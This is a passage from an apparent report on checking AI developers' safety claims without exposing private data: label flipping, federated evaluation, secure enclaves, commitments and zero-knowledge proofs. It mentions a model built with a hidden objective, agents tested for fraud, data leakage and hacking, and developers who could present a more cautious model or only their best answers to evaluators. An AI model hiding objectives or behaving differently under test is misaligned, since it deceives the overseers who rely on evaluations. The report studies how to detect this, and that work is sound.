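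A company that only needs to protect its raters can use a much simpler method. When each rater picks the better of two answers, software can flip each choice with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before the company publishes it. At ε = 1, that probability is 27%. A published "A" is then about 2.7 times as likely if the rater chose A as if the rater chose B, which is the most that differential privacy allows at that ε. Every rater can therefore plausibly deny giving a published label.

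If raters truly prefer the new model's answer 70% of the time, the published labels will show:

0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.59

Readers who know the flip rate f can recover the true rate:

true rate = (published rate - f) / (1 - 2f)

Flipping labels makes the estimate less precise. It narrows the gap between the published rate and 50%, so correcting for it magnifies the random error along with the gap. With 1,000 unflipped labels, the 70% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. Flipping at ε = 1 raises the margin to about 6.6 points, and getting it back to 2.8 takes about 5.4 times as many labels.

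| ε | Share of labels flipped | What a true 70% looks like | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 55% | About 20 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 59% | 5.4 times |
| 2 | 12% | 65% | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 2% | 69% | 1.1 times |

A training set with hundreds of thousands of comparisons can tolerate label flipping, but a small clinical study often can't. Suppose OpenAI's clinicians graded 315 answers from each model and found 40% of the old model's answers undesired and 20% of the new model's. The margin of error on the 20-point improvement would be about 7 points with the true grades and about 17 points after flipping at ε = 1, so the improvement would be barely distinguishable from chance.

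Flipping also protects only the labels. If the prompts came from real users, publishing them alongside the flipped labels would still expose those users.

### What outsiders can learn from synthetic data

Invented data is very good for testing code. In Wen and colleagues' study, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens, a fault that would have shown up with any made-up stories of realistic length. A developer that can't release its conversations could publish its evaluation code with a few dozen invented ones, and outsiders could look for similar faults. Outsiders could also use invented records to prepare a test that will later run on the real data inside a secure enclave.

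AI labels can show that a training method works in principle. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, used no human labels to build their public model with a hidden objective. A laboratory could use AI labels to test whether safe-completion training beats refusal training on its own model. A positive result would be good evidence for the method, provided that the judge wasn't closely related to the models that supplied the training data, but it would not confirm the size of the effect OpenAI measured.

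An artificial dataset also cannot confirm OpenAI's 52%. Suppose OpenAI trained a generator on the 630 graded responses and published 10,000 artificial ones. If the generator worked well, a recount would give about 52% again, even if mistakes in the original grades had distorted that figure. The extra records would make the result look more precise without adding any information about the two models. Outsiders also couldn't tell from the records whether OpenAI had made them from the clinicians' real grades.

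Rare expert judgements are the hardest to preserve. Gao and Yang's method discards groups of preferences with too few examples, because protecting the members of a small group would take too much noise. AI judges have a similar weakness. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that their verdicts tend to be alike and to avoid extreme grades.

Labels generated by models can hide disagreement among experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three examiners and 26 models the same 15 Thai bar exam answers and marking rules. They largely agreed on two of the three questions. On the other, some answers reached the right conclusion without citing the deciding section of the law, and the rules did not say how to mark this. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points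 out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Most of the models sided with the majority, and none consistently marked like the third examiner.

The study has too few answers to show how common such splits are, and the third examiner may have been too strict. But a researcher who picked a model judge for its agreement with the majority would reject any model that marked like that examiner. The same could happen if only one psychiatrist on a panel recognised that a kind-sounding reply would feed a patient's delusion.

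## Can a model be tested where the data is kept?

An artificial copy of private records can misrepresent the originals, so another option is to test the model where the originals are kept. Suppose three hospitals each hold conversations in which patients described suicidal thoughts, and none may share them with the others or with a university. Each hospital could still have the same chatbot answer its own patients' messages, ask its own clinicians to grade the answers, and report how often the chatbot failed. Researchers call this federated evaluation.

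### How federated evaluation works

1. The organisers and the data holders agree on the task, what counts as a failure, who grades the answers and how to calculate the score.
2. The organisers send every site the same software: a program that puts the site's records into a common format, the model, and a program that scores the results.
3. Each site runs the software on its own computers.
4. Someone at the site checks the output and releases only a summary, such as "10 failures in 50 cases".
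5. The organisers combine the summaries.

The idea of testing a model where the data is kept comes from federated learning, in which each site trains the model on its own data and repeatedly sends back changes to the model's parameters. A test sends back scores, which carry far less information than those changes, so it exposes patients to much less risk than training does.

For a claim like OpenAI's, federated evaluation is mainly useful for replicating the finding on new data. If three hospitals found fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, that would be good evidence that the improvement extends beyond OpenAI's own test. It would not show that the 630 graded responses produce the 52% figure, because OpenAI holds those responses. Outsiders could send OpenAI a scoring program to run on them, but OpenAI would control the data, the models and the computer, so readers would still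 have to trust the result it reported.

### MedPerf

The best-developed example is MedPerf, an open-source platform for testing medical AI. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes four roles. A benchmark committee, which can include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, chooses the medical problem, the labelling rules and the metrics. Data owners, such as hospitals, prepare and label their records. Model owners submit models. The platform provider runs a central server that records who has tested what but stores no patient data or models.

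Each test needs several approvals. The platform's administrator approves the benchmark, and the committee approves every model and dataset after a compatibility check. The data owner downloads the models, reviews them for safety, runs them and decides whether to upload the results. The run needs no network connection, so staff can more easily see what it produced before anything leaves the building.

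In pilot studies, the platform tested models that outline brain tumours, outline the pancreas, or recognise the stages of an operation from video. Only the surgical videos were private. In the other two studies, each "data owner" represented a public dataset. Those pilots therefore showed that the software worked, but gave little evidence of whether hospitals would take part.

A competition called the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge was a much harder trial. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on 41 models that outlined brain tumours in 2,625 cases at 32 institutions on six continents. The top models scored about equally well at any one hospital, but their scores varied much more between hospitals. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline, the top-ranked model's median score was above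 0.9 at most hospitals, yet it still failed badly on individual patients. A test at a few well-known centres could easily have missed the hospitals where the models did worse.

Computing time was a minor problem, since one graphics processor could run all 41 models on data from 100 patients in 86 hours. Setting up the software took several weeks of emails, shared log files and video calls, and even then five institutions ran only some of the models.

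MedPerf's organisers have since moved on to a larger study of brain scans taken after treatment. According to MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind the platform, 51 institutions had registered data for the study by August 2024. MLCommons later reported that the researchers had trained a model on 10,208 scans from 53 sites and were testing it on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe.

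### Combining the results

Suppose the three hospitals test an old and a new chatbot and report these invented results:

| Site | Cases | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 (2%) | 16 (4%) |
| B | 100 | 10 (10%) | 8 (8%) |
| C | 50 | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| All cases pooled | 550 | 28 (5.1%) | 29 (5.3%) |
| Simple average of the three rates | | 10.7% | 7.3% |

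The old model's failure rate is 5.1% if the organisers pool the cases and 10.7% if they average the sites' rates. Both figures are correct. Pooling gives the chance of failure for a case drawn at random from all 550, so site A has the most influence on the result. Averaging gives each hospital equal weight. Neither figure shows that the old model failed on one case in five at site C.

Which model looks safer also depends on the formula. The new one is slightly worse on the pooled cases and clearly better on the simple average, so an organiser who chose the formula after seeing the results could support either conclusion. Organisers should therefore fix the formula in advance and publish every site's results. Zenk and colleagues gave each hospital equal weight in their ranking so that the largest would not dominate. However, equal weighting gives the imprecise rates from small sites as much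 influence as the rest. With 10 failures in 50 cases, site C's true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

Sites also need to report counts for each model. If they sent only relative changes, the organisers would have a 100% increase from site A, a 20% decrease from B and a 50% decrease from C. Those changes average to a 10% increase, but the pooled rate rose by 4% and the simple average of the sites' rates fell by 31%. A figure like OpenAI's "52% fewer" cannot be combined with results from elsewhere unless the underlying rates are available.

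### Explaining an odd result

Site C's failure rate may be high because the chatbot serves patients there badly, because the clinicians there are stricter, or because the formatting program cut off half of each message. The organisers can't open the conversations to find out which.

Zenk and colleagues ran into this problem with labels. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 of their cases, and one of the organisers checked them and found major labelling errors in 125, about one in ten. Some outlines were empty, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the expert had marked blood as tumour. Leaving out the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, but the organisers could only establish this by looking at the scans, which federated evaluation is supposed to make unnecessary. Similarly, they could investigate why models failed only on scans that were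 already stored centrally.

Sites can do some of this checking themselves. When Zenk and colleagues sorted the cases by how well the expert's outline matched a leading model's, the fifth with the poorest match contained 68 of the 125 errors. A hospital could run the same comparison locally and have a second expert review that fifth. But this would miss errors that the model shares, and correcting only the labels that disagree with one model would bias the test in that model's favour.

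A related problem is that hospitals store and label data differently. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares several platforms, gives MedPerf only partial credit for making data consistent, because each benchmark has to supply its own preparation code. In the brain-scan study, each hospital typically used its own expert to label its scans. MLCommons is considering a shared pool of experts who would remotely label scans at many hospitals.

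Chatbots are even harder to grade. An expert can outline a tumour once and use that outline to score any number of models, but someone has to grade each chatbot's new answers. Clinicians at different hospitals may also disagree as much as the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did. Clinicians at every site could first grade the same 50 invented conversations, which would show how strict each group is. Comparing two models within each site would also help if the graders don't know which model wrote which answer, since strict clinicians would then be strict with both.

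### What a summary can give away

Suppose a clinic reports that 12 of its 50 test conversations mention suicide. One patient then withdraws consent, and the clinic next reports 11 of 49. Anyone who knows who withdrew can then tell that this patient had talked about suicide. A rule against reporting on groups of fewer than ten people would not have prevented this, because both reports comply with it.

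The clinic could keep the same dataset for the whole study, limit how many reports it releases, or add random noise to the counts, as differential privacy does. Each option has drawbacks. Keeping the dataset fixed may be impossible if a patient has the right to withdraw, and noise of one or two cases distorts the results much more at a site with 50 cases than at one with 400. Breaking the results down by topic helps organisers find where a model fails, but also produces more small counts that could identify someone.

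The scoring software is another risk because it comes from outside. A dishonest supplier could design it to hide pieces of patients' records in the last decimal places of a score. In MedPerf, the person approving the upload would catch this only if they knew what to look for. Accepting only whole-number counts leaves much less room to hide data.

### Getting the model to the data

MedPerf normally gives each site a copy of the model, so a test at 32 hospitals creates 32 more copies. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that this creates risks. Someone could steal the model or try to reconstruct its training data from it.

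Academic groups may accept that risk for a tumour model, but the developers of leading chatbots closely guard their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a test could stay secret. Models with public weights avoid the problem because a hospital with suitable hardware can download them.

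A closed model can instead stay on the developer's servers, with a small program at the hospital that sends it each case and collects the answer. Karargyris and colleagues planned for this with models such as GPT-4. But the conversations then leave the hospital, and the developer can see them. A contract that forbids the developer from keeping them may satisfy privacy law, but the hospital still has to trust that the developer won't train its next model on them. Secure enclaves can protect the model at the hospital, so the conversations don't have to leave. IT Brief New Zealand reports that MedPerf can now run in such enclaves on Google's cloud.

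### Language models and preference data

Very little of this work concerns alignment claims. MedPerf's main studies used scans and surgical video. In the closest case with a language model, Trask and colleagues tested a Google model on private safety prompts inside an enclave.

Researchers have done more work on training with scattered preference data. In federated preference learning, a server typically sends the same small reward model to several data holders. Each trains the model on its own comparisons and returns the changed parameters, which the server averages before starting another round. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) introduced an early version called FedBiscuit, in which the data holders train only a model that picks the better of two answers. The server later uses that model to train the chatbot.

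Averaging can erase real disagreement, as when psychiatrists' and family doctors' opposite preferences cancelled out in a single reward model. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by estimating what each data holder prefers and adjusting the reward to match. They split Anthropic's public 2022 comparisons among simulated holders, giving half of them only helpfulness comparisons and the other half only harmlessness comparisons. With ten holders, GPT-4o judged a small model trained this way to be more helpful than a fixed baseline 73% of the time, compared with 52% for FedBiscuit. With 100 holders, who each had less data, the rates fell to 60% and 43%.

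The result also depends on the formula for combining rewards. Suppose three groups score one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all score another 0.5. The first answer has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second wins if the server uses the lowest score to protect the least satisfied group. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared such formulas by treating each country in a public opinion survey as a data holder. They argue that the formula determines whose preferences the model follows, and propose giving more weight to groups the model has served badly so far.

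These experiments all simulate privacy with public data. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, gave five simulated participants 120 public comparisons each. The results suggest that hospitals could jointly test a training method on their clinicians' preferences without pooling the labels. But no hospital with private labels took part, and none of these experiments was designed to check a developer's published claim.

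### Joint testing by national institutes

Government AI institutes have tried a related arrangement, in which several countries share the work of one test. Their international network has run three of these joint tests. The second, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third examined whether AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, would commit fraud, leak sensitive information or succeed at hacking tasks.

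*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the agents for the fraud and leakage tests, while other countries translated the tasks and had people check the results in their own languages. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, so the institutes shared their materials freely, and no country had private data to keep within its borders.

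*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes methods that would still be useful in a federated test. In the hacking part, the UK, the EU and Australia first ran the same models with identical settings to check that their set-ups matched, and only then varied the settings. The summary notes that earlier exercises had shown how much small changes in method can affect results. It also reports that two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of the fraud and leakage cases, and were more lenient in most languages. Hospitals that replaced their clinicians with an AI judge to save money could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

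The institutes could also read full transcripts of the agents' work. These showed that the agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed, so the failure rates may have understated the agents' abilities. If each country had kept its transcripts and sent only a failure rate, the others could not have noticed these faults.

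## Can a test run without either side seeing the other's secrets?

Suppose a group of psychiatrists has written 500 conversations in which invented users describe suicidal thoughts. They want to test a closed chatbot with these conversations now and next year's model with them later. If they send the conversations through the chatbot's ordinary interface, they have to trust the developer with the whole test. They could instead run the model on their own computers, as hospitals do with MedPerf, but then the developer has to trust them with the weights.

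### Five conditions for a safe exchange

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe arrangements that let agreed people learn agreed facts from private information and nothing else. Secret ballots are an ancient example, since everyone learns the total and nobody learns how a neighbour voted. The paper splits the problem into five conditions. In the psychiatrists' case, they would mean:

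- Input privacy. The computer processes the conversations and the weights without showing either to the other side, or to the computer's owner.
- Output privacy. Nobody can work out the inputs from the results. A single failure rate gives away almost nothing about the conversations. But if the developer received the model's answers, it could guess much of what the invented users had said.
- Input verification. Each side can confirm that the other supplied the right material. The psychiatrists need to know that they are testing the model the public uses, and not a more cautious version made for the occasion. The developer needs to know that the test contains all 500 conversations, and not only the 50 hardest.
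- Output verification. Both sides can confirm that the agreed program calculated the score from that material.
- Flow governance. Both sides agree who may start, change or stop the test and who receives the results, and neither can alter this alone.

These conditions often conflict, because people usually verify something by looking at it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) argues that in AI, too, hiding the inputs can leave the recipient unable to judge whether the result is accurate. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a driving licence. A bar needs to know only that a customer is old enough, but the card also shows other personal details, and a birth date cut out of the card would convince nobody. Similarly, an expert's label of "undesired" is much less convincing to someone who can't read the answer it describes.

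The traditional solution is a trusted inspector who sees everything, but this adds another party who could misuse the data. Trask and colleagues argued in 2020 that software could avoid this by letting auditors run specific tests on data they never see. That would work well for recounting the grades on OpenAI's 630 responses, but less well for judging whether the grades were right, because a clinician would have to read the conversations.

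Homomorphic encryption keeps inputs private by computing directly on encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation does so by dividing the work among several computers so that none of them holds the complete inputs. Both slow language models considerably, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). The two main trials with AI developers used secure enclaves instead.

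### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that encrypts a computation in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Double Blind Evals*, their 2026 paper on testing closed models:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.
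2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer calculates a hash of the next one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash.
4. The chip signs a report that lists the hashes. This signed report is called an attestation.
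5. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
6. The report contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Each side uses it to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that particular enclave, and only then sends its secrets.

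A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it represents. The software's makers therefore need to publish the source code and ensure that anyone who builds the program from it gets exactly the same file. If someone then substitutes another program, a single honest person can expose it by rebuilding the original and publishing evidence that the hashes don't match. The lowest layers of code in the processor are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

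Attestation identifies the software but does not guarantee that it is secure or correct. If the software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report. Attestation also does not detect honest mistakes. An enclave running Wen and colleagues' training code would have attested correctly to the program that cut the stories short.

The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, or if the manufacturer helps the operator cheat. Older enclaves also had security flaws, including some that let attackers infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. That risk is probably acceptable for 500 test conversations, but a leading developer may reasonably be more cautious with its weights, which are worth far more to a thief.

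### Sharing an enclave between two organisations

Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company, but the psychiatrists and the developer also need protection from each other. In the classic version of this problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that takes both balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the enclave's attestation before sending a balance.

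Testing a model is harder because the programs may be secret as well. The code that runs a model can reveal how its developer built it, and evaluators may want to hide how they grade. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code, while software guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two sets of numbers but not opening a network connection. The hidden code could then calculate with the other side's data but not send it anywhere.

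This rule prevents leaks, but it doesn't ensure a fair test. A developer could use only approved functions and still run a more cautious model than the one it sells.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

The first of the two trials took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used no secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

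Each organisation put its material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program, which both organisations then read and approved. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud received the real model and questions, ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

All this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the test. That work would have taken much longer with a more complicated program, but not with a longer list of questions.

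The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but it could not show that a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole design, which a developer would often want to hide.

### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, in an enclave. They were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

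AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons that tests how models respond to hazardous requests. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their suppliers had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and few members of the working groups that wrote the grading criteria had seen the prompts. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

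The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both request an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to work closely together, they exchange fake versions of the model or the test to develop against.
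5. Each uploads its secrets and its code, blacking out parts of the code if necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever parties they chose.

The pilot ran on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

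The psychiatrists could use the same arrangement. They would write the conversations, take the model's answers out of the enclave and grade them as clinicians normally do. If the enclave worked as intended, they could reuse the conversations on the next model. This would be a replication with new data, so it could support OpenAI's claim of improvement but couldn't confirm the original 52%.

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, based on a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100, and report no measurement from the pilot. The missing measurement hardly matters for a test of this size, because even several times that overhead would add little expense. They found that the main obstacle was the time people needed for legal agreements and code review.

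### How much the evaluators still had to trust Google

The 2026 paper acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Gemini relies on proprietary code that Google could not easily replace with open libraries, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or limit it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, which meant relying more on Google's assurance that the hidden parts would not copy the prompts.

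Google also owned the model, operated the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users even from a dishonest cloud operator, but that protection is weaker if the operator also decides whether the attestation is valid. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys.

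The 2024 trial was better in this respect because it used Microsoft's cloud and attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, none of which belonged to the model's supplier or the evaluator. A future test of Gemini could also use another company's attestation service. AVERI's decision was reasonable, since Google had little to gain from stealing a small set of safety prompts and would have risked a scandal. But evaluators who are willing to rely on a developer's incentives could often use a contract instead.

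The paper also describes no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to the public. Evaluators could partly test this by sending harmless questions to both versions and comparing the answers, but a version that behaved differently only on dangerous requests would still pass.

Neither the paper nor Google DeepMind's announcement gives any safety scores, and the paper does not state how many prompts AVERI used. The paper also gives the benchmark version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, so readers can't be sure which grading criteria applied. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest are from the partner organisations. The pilot is good evidence that a company will put a closed model into such a test, but these accounts don't show how safe the model was.

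### Fixing the evidence in advance

Cryptography can help verify inputs, which the pilot largely left to trust. The simplest tool is a commitment, a published hash that identifies a file's exact contents without revealing them. When OpenAI announced its 52%, it could have published a hash of the file containing the 630 responses and their grades. An auditor who gained access two years later could then hash the file and confirm that nobody had changed it.

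Short files need extra protection. If a file held only one grade, anyone could hash the words "undesired" and "acceptable" and see which one matched. Adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

OpenAI could also commit to each response separately. An auditor could then choose 60 of the 630 responses at random and ask the clinicians who graded them whether the recorded grades were theirs. The sample would miss every altered grade only about 0.1% of the time if someone had altered 63 grades, but 55% of the time if they had altered six.

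Commitments could also show how many studies a developer ran. If the developer had to register a commitment to the prompts and grading rules before each expert study, anyone could compare the number of commitments with the number of studies it published. This depends on the developer registering every study, which a contract or a regulator would have to enforce.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

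A commitment fixes a model but does not show that the model wrote a particular answer. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the model's weights. The proof must always let an honest prover convince the verifier, almost never let a false claim pass, and reveal nothing to the verifier except that the claim is true.

Checking a calculation can take less work than doing it, as an example from matrix multiplication shows. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's computation. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two grids of numbers, A and B, gives a third grid, C. Each grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications.

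The verifier can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and check whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million multiplications. If any number in C is wrong, the two sides of the equation will almost certainly differ, provided the verifier draws r from a large enough range. The company must not know r before it commits to C, or it could design an error that passes.

In this simple version the verifier sees all three grids. In a zero-knowledge system they stay hidden. The company commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then answers random questions about them without revealing their contents. Software can derive the questions from a hash of the commitments, which the company cannot predict before it has fixed its answers, so no person has to ask them. The whole exchange then becomes a single file that anyone can check later.

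### Anthropic's FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system of this kind called FlashProve, which the company built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. A model provider first commits to a set of weights and can then attach a proof to each reply showing that the committed model produced it. A user could then detect a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the replies.

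The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The performance figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the length limit comes from Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
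| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 processor cores |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use of the model | About 72 times as much across runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load |
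| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an earlier preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. FlashProve can prove about 16,500 tokens in that time. Much of the difference may come from hardware, since the earlier figure was for a single processor core.

FlashProve gains speed by doing work only for active parameters. It also proves requests in batches after the model has answered, and loads the weights into the GPU a piece at a time, so one 80 GB GPU is enough.

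An overhead of 72 to 94 times ordinary use would be prohibitive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but practical for a clinical evaluation. Razzaq reports that proving a batch of 24 requests takes a little under four minutes. If proofs for OpenAI's models took the same resources as proofs for Maverick, one H100 could produce them for 630 responses in about an hour and 40 minutes. The proofs would fill nearly 12 GB, and checking them one after another would take about three hours.

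The length limit is a more serious problem because 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, must cover both the conversation and the reply. A user's distress may emerge only over a much longer exchange. Anthropic also tested a version of Maverick with weights rounded to 4 bits. A company that serves its model at a different precision would need a proof for that version.

The proof software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol has the three required properties. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one used in practice on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and a person still has to compare them. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally checked. A mistake there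 shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

### What a proof of an answer leaves open

A valid proof shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. For the self-harm study, it could show exactly which model version wrote each graded response.

If the developer attached similar proofs to its public replies, users could also confirm that they were getting the model the clinicians had tested. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) gave this use considerable attention, and the workshop's report describes it as technically feasible and commercially useful, since an evaluation's results may no longer apply once a developer modifies the model.

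FlashProve does not hide the prompts from the developer, because the developer runs the model. It therefore can't replace an enclave for a private test, but the two could be used together. The enclave could record a commitment to the weights it loaded, and the developer could use FlashProve to prove that its public replies came from those committed weights.

| What someone wants to know | Enclave with attestation | Proof like FlashProve's |
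|---|---|---|
| Were the test prompts hidden from the developer? | Yes, if the evaluator can inspect or restrict the code | No |
| Were the weights hidden from the evaluator? | Yes | Yes |
| Which weights produced this answer? | The ones the developer loaded | The ones the developer committed to |
| Does the public get the same model? | No evidence | Yes, for replies that come with a matching proof |
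| Was the model trained on the data the developer describes? | No evidence | No evidence |
| Are the experts' labels sound? | No evidence | No evidence |
| What must people trust? | The chip makers and whoever verifies the attestation | The cryptography and the verifier software |

An answer that really came from the model may still not be typical. A developer could generate ten answers to a prompt and submit a proof for only the best one. If the model fails 40% of the time at random, all ten answers will fail only about once in 10,000 prompts. The proved answers would look almost perfect, although users would get a bad answer 40% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance, or by running the test in an enclave that generates one answer per prompt.

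### Proving what a model was trained on

A claim that expert data made a model safer requires evidence about how the model was trained. In principle, a developer could commit to the data and the starting model, then prove every step that led to the final weights. But work on zero-knowledge proofs has concentrated on models' answers and on fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Full training takes far more computation. If proving a training run took 72 times as much computation as the run itself, each three-day run in Chandna and colleagues' study would have needed another 216 days on the same eight processors.

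Researchers have also proposed spot checks, which take much less computation. The developer commits to the training data and its order, and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. A verifier picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and compares the results. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. The verifier also has to see the data for those intervals, unless the check runs in an enclave.

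Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 50. If the developer lied about the data in 100 of them, the verifier would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all, but if the developer lied about only one, the chance of missing it would be 95%. One interval could easily hold 630 test conversations. Spot checks can therefore support the claim that a model came mostly from the stated data, but they are poor evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test.

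To check directly for overlap, the developer could load its training data into an enclave and the psychiatrists could load their 500 conversations. A program could then report only how many conversations appeared in both. But it would miss reworded conversations, and it would work only if the developer loaded everything it had trained on. A commitment made during training would stop the developer from removing records later, but outsiders would still need evidence that the committed data was complete.

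### Rerunning a training experiment in an enclave

Some claims about private training data could be tested by repeating the experiment inside an enclave. Neither the 2024 trial nor the Gemini pilot trained a model, but the method doesn't rule it out. To test Yuan and colleagues' comparison of safe completion with refusal training, OpenAI could load the private data, outsiders could review the training code, and the enclave could train a small model both ways and test the results. The outsiders could also request variations, such as a run with shuffled labels, without seeing any of the records.

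Memory would limit the size of the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 2.8 billion parameters takes about 45 GB. Direct preference optimisation also needs a frozen copy of the starting model, which adds about 6 GB. That would fit on an H100 like the one in the Gemini pilot, with some room left for the calculations. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 128 GB and would not fit without memory-saving methods.

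Larger experiments would require enclaves that span many processors, which Trask and colleagues list as future work. Such clusters could leak details of a model through the timing of messages between processors, according to the report on the 2024 trial. For now, an enclave could plausibly repeat a preference-training experiment at the scale Gao and Yang used. That could test a method, but not show how large its effect is in GPT-5.

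Outsiders would also find it harder to investigate anything odd. In an enclave, Chandna and colleagues could still have read the line of code that cut the stories short, unless someone had redacted it. But they would have seen only the outputs that both sides had agreed to release, and each new question would have needed another approval. Even at the pace of the 2024 trial, 30 rounds would take 14 hours of joint meetings.

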